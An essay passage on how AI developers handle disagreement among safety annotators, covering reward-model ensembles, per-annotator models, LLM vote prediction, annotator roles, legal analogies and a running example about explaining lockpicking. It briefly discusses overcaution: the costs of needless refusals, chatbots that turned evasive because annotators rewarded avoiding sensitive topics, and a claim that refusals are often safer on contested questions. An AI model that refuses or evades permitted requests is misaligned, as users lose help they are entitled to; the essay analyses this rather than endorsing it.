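1. Train one reward model to match the observed vote shares.
2. Calculate the remaining error on each pair.
3. Train another reward model, from the same starting point, to predict that error.
4. Add it to the ensemble and adjust all the weights.
5. Repeat until the error on separate data stops falling.

They tested ensembles of up to eight reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated summaries, and a larger set in which ten AI reward models supplied the votes. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the best result a single reward function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. The models in each ensemble also ranked responses differently from one another.

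The single-function benchmark is easy to beat, however, because Halpern and colleagues count a single function's prediction as either 0% or 100%. When annotators split 75–25, such a prediction has a squared error of at least 0.0625. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 75% and avoid this error. Always predicting 50% also beats the benchmark on any dataset where the majority's average share is below 75%, as it is in MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). The results on the other two datasets, where the share is 76% and 84%, are therefore more informative. A comparison with a single reward model trained on soft labels would be even more informative.

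Matching the votes on pairs isn't enough to learn what groups of people want. Suppose half of all annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank B, A, C and half C, A, B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population, and A is nobody's favourite in the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons without annotator identities can't distinguish such cases, and that finding people's favourites would require rankings or choices from larger sets.

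A pairwise-calibrated ensemble can represent differences in criteria, since its reward functions can rank responses in different orders. But it will also represent indecision as a difference in criteria. If every annotator has a 0.75 probability of choosing A over B, the ensemble will contain some reward functions that always rank A higher and others that always rank B higher. It can't represent differences in strictness, because it learns only from comparisons.

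Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate chatbot on each reward function. A developer could then show users several answers, pick the chatbot that fits a user's stated preference, or choose one at random according to the reward functions' weights. They caution that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer for highly contested or sensitive questions.

### Models that use annotators' identities

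A record of who cast each vote lets a model learn from the way one person's choices hang together. Poddar and colleagues proposed a reward model of this kind in 2024. One part of the model reads a few comparisons by the same user and summarises them as a list of numbers, z. The other part scores responses in light of that summary:

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

The model learns summaries that help it predict the user's other choices, without being told what the numbers in z mean. The sports groups found by Verheyen and Storms show how this could work. In the simplified example, a person who picks hiking over darts as the better example of a sport has a little over an 80% chance of belonging to the second group. A model that has learned the two patterns can use that choice to predict the person's answers about chess or billiards. Such models can capture criteria but not cut-offs.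 Halpern and colleagues object that these models sometimes rely on strong assumptions about the hidden variable, and that personalising a chatbot this closely risks creating echo chambers.

For yes-or-no labels, a developer can give a classifier one output per annotator. The outputs share most of the network, and each adds its own final layer:

P(annotator c says "unsafe") = σ(b_c + w_c · h(x))

Here h(x) is the network's numerical description of the text, b_c is a constant for annotator c, and w_c is that annotator's list of weights. Two annotators with the same weights but different constants have different cut-offs. Different weights can represent different criteria. The method can capture both kinds of difference, but estimating them requires many labels from each annotator.

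Kurniawan and colleagues found that ensembles built from individual annotators' labels generally did no better than models trained on soft labels. But they scored the models only against majority labels and vote shares, which don't measure how well a model predicts which people would dissent.

The competition described in Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues' *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) tested that ability directly. Teams had to predict both the vote shares and each annotator's own label. The table gives the errors for individual labels, averaged over annotators. For rating scales, the error is the distance between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the scale's length.

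| Task | Annotators | Best system's error | Error from always giving the most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrases, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The top three systems overall predicted individual labels first and then combined them into vote shares, so modelling individuals can also help a developer predict the spread of labels. The two tasks with four annotators may look easiest because the leading systems used those annotators' written explanations of their labels as input, and an explanation can reveal much of the answer.

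Only the winning system did significantly better on the irony dataset than a baseline that always gives the most frequent label. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest this was because the dataset had too many annotators. That can't be the whole explanation, because several systems beat the same baseline on the sarcasm dataset, which had more annotators and fewer labels from each.

The winning system put as many of an annotator's past labels as possible into a language model's prompt and used the model to predict the next one, so it didn't need a separate output or hidden variable for each person. The past labels improved predictions substantially, while demographic information made almost no difference. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second with a similar method that used ten past labels per annotator. A person's past labels reflect both strictness and criteria,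 so these systems can use both, but they don't report them separately. The competition tested only annotators whose labels had appeared in training, so its results are weak evidence of how the systems would perform for new users.

Even when a model can predict each annotator's labels, the developer has to decide whose labels count. Gordon and colleagues made this choice explicit in 2022 with a method called jury learning. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system then draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would label a new text and combines the predicted labels into a verdict.

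Suppose the model predicts that 70% of women and 40% of men would call a comment toxic. On average, a jury that is half women would cast 55% of its votes for "toxic", and one that is a quarter women would cast 47.5%, so the verdict could change. In data like PluriHarms, where annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, changing the jury's demographics would usually change the verdict only for texts where the vote was already close. Selecting jurors by their past labels could make a bigger difference.

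### Language models in place of missing votes

Collecting many votes per item is expensive, so developers may ask a language model to predict how people would split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested such predictions on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot responses. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which are trained with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as those to mathematics problems.

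Repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for the votes of many people. In over 90% of comparisons, a model's direct estimate of the share of people who would say yes was closer to the human vote share than the share of yeses in ten samples of its own answer.

The table shows results for heavily disputed items, where the minority share of the vote was between a third and a half. Each figure is the average distance between the predicted and actual vote shares. The two middle columns show averages over five model sizes, and the last column shows results for a small language model that the researchers trained on human vote shares.

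| Task | Chat models, reasoning step by step | Reasoning models | Small model trained on human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
| Hate speech | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

Reasoning models did worse than chat models on disputed items in all five tasks, but results on random samples were mixed. Step-by-step reasoning generally helped the chat models, so Ni and colleagues suspect the problem is training on questions with one right answer. In a small sample of cases where the two kinds of model disagreed, the reasoning models' responses usually focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. The chat models' responses focused more on people's different backgrounds. The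 training explanation is plausible but unproven, because the paired models differed in more than this part of their training.

A rule that always answered 50% would be off by at most 0.167 on these items, a smaller error than any large model's average in the table. The small model probably did well on chatbot preferences because it gave cautious answers. On a random sample, its uncertainty had almost no correlation (0.003) with human disagreement. The best large models reached about 0.2, so none of them could reliably predict which comparisons people would disagree on.

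Human votes were more useful for hate speech, where a small model trained on them reached a correlation of 0.55 on a random sample, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. A developer could therefore collect several votes on part of a dataset and train a model to estimate disagreement on the rest, but should check the model's estimates on each new kind of item.

Models also had partial success in other tests. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) asked four open models to consider several perspectives on hateful, offensive and abusive text. The models could predict multiple perspectives without examples, but adding examples often failed to produce the full range of human judgements. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites newer research in which the distributions of model labels partly matched human ones and varied between models. Ni and colleagues' models date from early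 2025 or before, so current models may do better.

Even an accurate vote share would show only how annotators' judgments are spread. To infer the cut-offs or criteria behind those judgments, a model needs information about individual annotators. Consistent with this, GPT-4.1 predicted a person's harm ratings better from that person's own past ratings than from the group's averages in an experiment by Li and colleagues.

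*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested a more basic question, whether language models represent graded concepts as people do. It used items from the classic category experiments, including those of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg, and examined the lists of numbers that represent these words in language models. Words from the same human category tended to form clusters, so the models had learned the broad categories. But a word's closeness to its category's name matched human typicality ratings only weakly. For example, a model might group "robin" and "penguin" with other birds without placing "robin" closer than "penguin" to "bird".

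That result concerns the models' internal representations of words. A model might still give human-like answers if asked directly how typical a penguin is of birds. But the result does mean developers shouldn't assume that distances between a model's representations measure how far a text belongs to a category such as "harmful". They would first need to compare those distances with people's judgements of the same texts.

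## Who should decide a borderline case

Even a model that perfectly predicts how annotators will split can't settle what a chatbot should do when someone asks how locksmiths open a lock without its key. It has to send answer A, answer B or something else. Knowing how far answer A belongs to the category "unsafe" isn't enough either, because the best choice also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that sending A would be a mistake. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

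p > cost of a needless refusal / (cost of a needless refusal + cost of an unsafe answer)

Suppose the probability p that answer A is unsafe is 0.6. If an unsafe answer is four times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold for refusing is 0.2 and the chatbot should refuse. If a needless refusal is twice as bad as an unsafe answer, the threshold is 0.67 and the chatbot should send A. The 60% vote for "unsafe" is not the same as p, since annotators may disagree because their values differ, not because they are uncertain about a fact. Somebody has to decide how bad each mistake is relative to the other, and it is unclear how much say the annotators should have.

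### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear what annotators' judgements are for, and distinguishes three possible roles. In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to review. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers.

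Annotators in the evidence role tell the designers something they didn't know, either a fact or what a community believes. In the authority role, their votes bind the designers, whether or not the votes are right, because the annotators represent the public. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". The group would need random or representative membership, and the developer would have to consent to its decisions.

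The table applies these roles to the 3–2 vote on answer A.

| Role | A suitable question | Who should vote | What the two "safe" votes mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does A fit company policy? | People who judge as the designers would | Probably errors, unless the designers agree with them |
| Evidence about a fact | Would A help someone break in? | People who know about locks or burglary | Evidence that the majority may be wrong |
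| Evidence about a community | Would most people around you call A unsafe? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A sign that opinion in the community is divided |
| Authority | Should the chatbot be able to send A? | A random or representative sample | The losing side of a vote, which may deserve protection |

Coyne notes that a developer can defend majority voting on factual questions with an argument from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If annotators judge independently and are right more often than wrong, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right. But a narrow majority is weak evidence. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time, and "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely beforehand. A 5–0 vote would then be right 98.6% of the time, but a 3–2 vote only 70% of the time, the same as a single annotator. The dissenters might also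 include the only person in the group who knows how burglars work. Coyne adds that people in a particular social position may foresee harms that outsiders miss, so a varied group matters more than a proportional one for identifying harms.

In the authority role, a minority can reasonably accept losing a vote if it has a fair chance of winning others. A group that loses every time has a stronger complaint, and the developer may need to give its votes extra weight.

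Coyne argues that the extension and authority roles are incompatible because a developer can't claim that annotators speak for the public while removing those who disagree with the company. Doing both could also let the developer shift responsibility for its own choices onto the annotators. Unclear instructions cause a related problem. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that an annotator couldn't tell whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own.

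Coyne recommends assigning different questions to different people. People with relevant knowledge would judge factual accuracy, a sample of the community would judge offensiveness, representatives of the public would settle political controversies, and the company would choose the chatbot's style. For answer A, a developer could ask security experts how much the explanation adds to what a burglar can already find, and ask someone else whether that much risk is acceptable. Coyne acknowledges that someone would still have to weigh these judgements against each other, and says the same three roles are available for that decision.

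### A written line or each annotator's own view

Developers must also decide how much freedom to give annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, under which everyone applies one written standard, from descriptive ones, under which each annotator gives their own view. Prescriptive guidelines suit a company that wants to enforce its policy, and descriptive guidelines suit a researcher who wants to know what people believe. Röttger and colleagues think the worst choice is to specify neither, because the labels then neither follow a consistent standard nor give a clear picture of people's views.

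They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidelines | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed | 93.7% | 0.78 |
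| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group agreed no more than the descriptive group, so it was the detailed guidelines that raised agreement, not the impersonal question. This shows that annotators can set aside their own cut-offs and criteria when they have enough instruction. High agreement doesn't establish that the guidelines chose a good cut-off, though, because annotators could agree just as closely on a bad one.

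There is still a good case for a fixed line. Suppose a policy allows general explanations of how locks work but forbids step-by-step instructions for opening a particular model of lock. It would treat a hobbyist, a landlord and a novelist the same way, and each could know in advance what to expect. Anyone who found the policy too strict could point to the sentence they objected to, which they couldn't do with thousands of anonymous votes. Röttger and colleagues make this point about accountability.

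A fixed line separates some nearly identical answers. Lawmakers accept the same problem when they set a voting age, although people are no wiser on their eighteenth birthday than they were the day before. People can have good reasons to want a line even when there is no good reason for its exact position.

The first objection to a fixed line is that the people who write it have to decide what counts as a "general" explanation. As Oesterling and colleagues observed of ambiguous policies, making the wording clearer can mean taking a side. Röttger and colleagues warn that this process may ignore minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. A rule against explaining how to open locks does little harm to people who can afford a locksmith but more to people who can't. Once annotators have learned to apply the rule, their labels no longer show objections to it.

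Descriptive guidelines would record those objections, but Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. They also note that without a written standard, a developer can't easily tell a sincere minority view from a mistake.

### Discretion when the rules run out

No policy covers every case. Röttger and colleagues report that the guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021, and argue that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Courts have long had to deal with this problem. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) draws on three legal theorists to compare the courts' methods with those of AI developers.

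H.L.A. Hart held that a general word has a core of clear cases and a fringe of cases that its meaning doesn't settle. In the fringe, a judge has to make a new choice in light of social aims. Hart thought this was unavoidable, because lawmakers can't foresee every situation and don't know in advance what they would want in each one.

Ronald Dworkin gave judges less freedom. He thought a judge should look for interpretations that fit past decisions and then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. He also thought judges should usually respect majority opinion, but less so when basic rights are at stake. Caputo proposes giving AI systems similar higher-order principles to protect minorities, but admits that it is unclear how to train systems to follow them. Under such a principle, a developer might let a majority decide about locks but not about insults aimed at a religious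 minority.

Cass Sunstein doubts that judges need to agree on deep principles. They can compare a new case with decided ones and agree on the result for different reasons. Two people might both allow answer A because it resembles a library book about locks, even if one cares about free access to information and the other about hobbyists.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much discretion annotators use. They took the 21 "seed" principles, such as "be helpful", from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which Anthropic consulted the public about principles for a chatbot. They then had GPT-4o judge which of two responses better followed each principle. If some principles favour one response and others favour the other, the annotator has to choose between them. The lock example is such a conflict, since helpfulness favours A and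 caution favours B. Conflicts arose in about 15–20% of pairs in two safety datasets. In the other pairs, either no principle favoured a response, or at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other, which the researchers call a consensus.

Human annotators went against the consensus in 28.9% of such cases in Anthropic's harmlessness data, and in 14% to 20% of cases in a dataset from Peking University, depending on the question. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong because the annotators had never been asked to apply these 21 principles. The measure also counts a single principle as a consensus if the other 20 are neutral. And when GPT-4o itself chose between the responses, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, so the measure partly captures disagreement with GPT-4o.

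Buyl and colleagues' comparison with courts is more convincing. A court's decision applies to one dispute at first, and higher courts can correct it before many others follow it. A chatbot can repeat an annotator's questionable choice in millions of conversations, and nobody has written down the reasons for it. They therefore call for datasets that document such choices and for people to review them.

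### Rules for reading rules

Courts also limit discretion with conventions about how to read a law. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether similar conventions help language models. They adapted 56 rules from an early version of Claude's constitution and asked five models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The disagreement is milder than this suggests, because one dissenter out of five is enough to count. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, the five would be unanimous in only about half of the conversations.

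The researchers then gave all five models the same instruction for reading a rule, chosen from 12 that they modelled on legal conventions. One instruction was to read the rule narrowly, by its words, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models generally agreed with each other more when they shared an instruction, although for some rules only a few of the 12 helped.

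The choice of instruction could decide whether answer A is allowed. A narrow reading of a rule against helping with crime would allow A, because opening your own lock is not a crime. A broad reading might forbid it, because the rule is meant to prevent burglary. Giving everyone the same instruction makes their decisions more consistent, but whoever chooses the instruction also moves the cut-off.

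He and colleagues also had a language model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement among 12 simulated readers, each following a different instruction. They measured disagreement with a score that is 0 when all readers agree and 1 when they split evenly.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
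| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

The torture rule suggests that some of the improvement may have come from settling how to treat irrelevant conversations, more than how to treat borderline ones. A cake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so readers could disagree about whether it breaks the original rule, but it plainly doesn't promote torture, so it complies with the new one. The new rule also requires less than the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that people may consistently read a rule in a way its author didn't intend.

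### Deciding by precedent

Precedent gives a decision-maker past cases to compare with the new one. A team at the University of Washington proposed a collection of such cases for AI systems in *Case Repositories* (2023), as a complement to written principles. Caputo, who later began working with the team, describes how they built it:

1. The team collected starting cases, for example from an online forum for legal advice.
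2. Experts compared possible chatbot responses and explained which facts would change their minds, such as the age of the people involved.
3. A language model produced new versions of each case by varying those facts.
4. Members of the public judged how well a chatbot's responses suited the new cases.

The new versions of the lock request might vary whether the user owns the lock, names a particular model or mentions that the owner is away. People who can't agree on a definition of "unsafe" may still agree about many of these versions, and the changes that alter their verdicts would show which facts matter to them.

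Early results for precedents are encouraging. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people and language models use past decisions to make new ones for five groups and communities. This significantly improved accuracy in four of the five, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 points for language models. Accuracy here means agreement with a reference answer, so the method could reproduce a community's bad decisions as faithfully as its good ones.

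Caputo's main criticism is that any two cases are alike in countless ways, and the collection of cases can't determine which similarities count. In the Washington team's version, experts choose the relevant similarities, which reintroduces their own values. Caputo links this legal debate to psychologists' debate over whether people categorise by remembered examples. In the exemplar model, changing either the remembered cases or the weight on each feature was enough to reverse the likely verdict on answer A.

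Precedent can also preserve a result reached by chance. If the first lock case had split 3–2 because several judges were undecided, a second hearing might have gone the other way. Later cases would still follow the first decision, which would at least make them predictable.

### Disagreement as an end in itself

These methods all try to reach a decision that people can accept despite their differences. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the differences are valuable in themselves (*Selbstzweck* is German for "end in itself"). They say that language researchers first treated disagreement among annotators as noise, and later as a signal that could improve models. They want developers to preserve it because it embodies the variety of human values. On this view, a developer should keep the dissenting votes on answer A even if those votes don't make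 a classifier more accurate.

They don't want to preserve misclicks or misread instructions, and they concede that these are still hard to separate from real differences. They rely partly on Zhang and colleagues' tentative estimate that error explains less than a quarter of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

Prejudice is a harder problem for their argument. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. These annotators may have followed their instructions and given their sincere opinions, so removing misclicks would leave their labels in place. A chatbot that acted on those labels would treat ordinary speech as abuse and silence the people who use it.

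Some sincere disagreements also rest on factual mistakes. Suppose the three annotators who called answer A unsafe would change their minds if they learned that any library has a book with the same explanation. Telling them would end the disagreement, and it is hard to see what anyone would lose. This suggests that the important thing is to give each person's view a fair hearing, and that disagreement has value only if it remains afterward.

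A defender could reply that developers shouldn't decide which views are prejudiced, since they might discard inconvenient ones. That is a good reason to keep every vote on record, where outsiders can check what the developer did with it, but the chatbot needn't act on every vote. Xu, Santosh and Plank themselves suggest that when a system needs a single decision, it should imitate courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions.

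### What the chatbot could send

The developer could follow that model by having the chatbot send answer A to everyone and recording both sides' reasons. Users would get equal treatment, and a later reviewer could reopen the question if the objectors turned out to be right. In the meantime, the objectors would have to accept a decision they opposed.

A hedged answer is meant to satisfy both sides. Answer A is already partly hedged, since it describes the technique only in general terms and adds a warning. Hedging works well when people disagree about a fact, because the chatbot can report the uncertainty, but less well when they disagree about whether the technique should appear at all. An even vaguer version might be useless to a hobbyist and still worry the objectors. Caputo notes that some early chatbots became evasive because annotators rewarded them for avoiding sensitive subjects. If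 the chatbot refuses, an explanation at least lets the user understand and challenge the decision.

A third option is to adapt the answer to the user. Caputo suggests that people might set the values of the AI systems they use in daily life, so that the majority's morality doesn't govern private conversations. This makes sense for tone, length or religious observance, where the user bears most of the consequences. With locks, the risk falls on other people, who had no say in the user's settings. The chatbot could ask why the user wants to know, but a burglar could lie and say he is locked out.

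Finally, the chatbot could pass the request to a person, in line with Buyl and colleagues' call for human review. A reviewer could consider the details of the conversation, and the decision could serve as a precedent. But the reviewer would need a cut-off too, and might waver like any other annotator. Review also takes time and money, and an answer the next morning would be too late for someone locked out at midnight. It therefore suits rare requests with serious consequences better than common ones like this.
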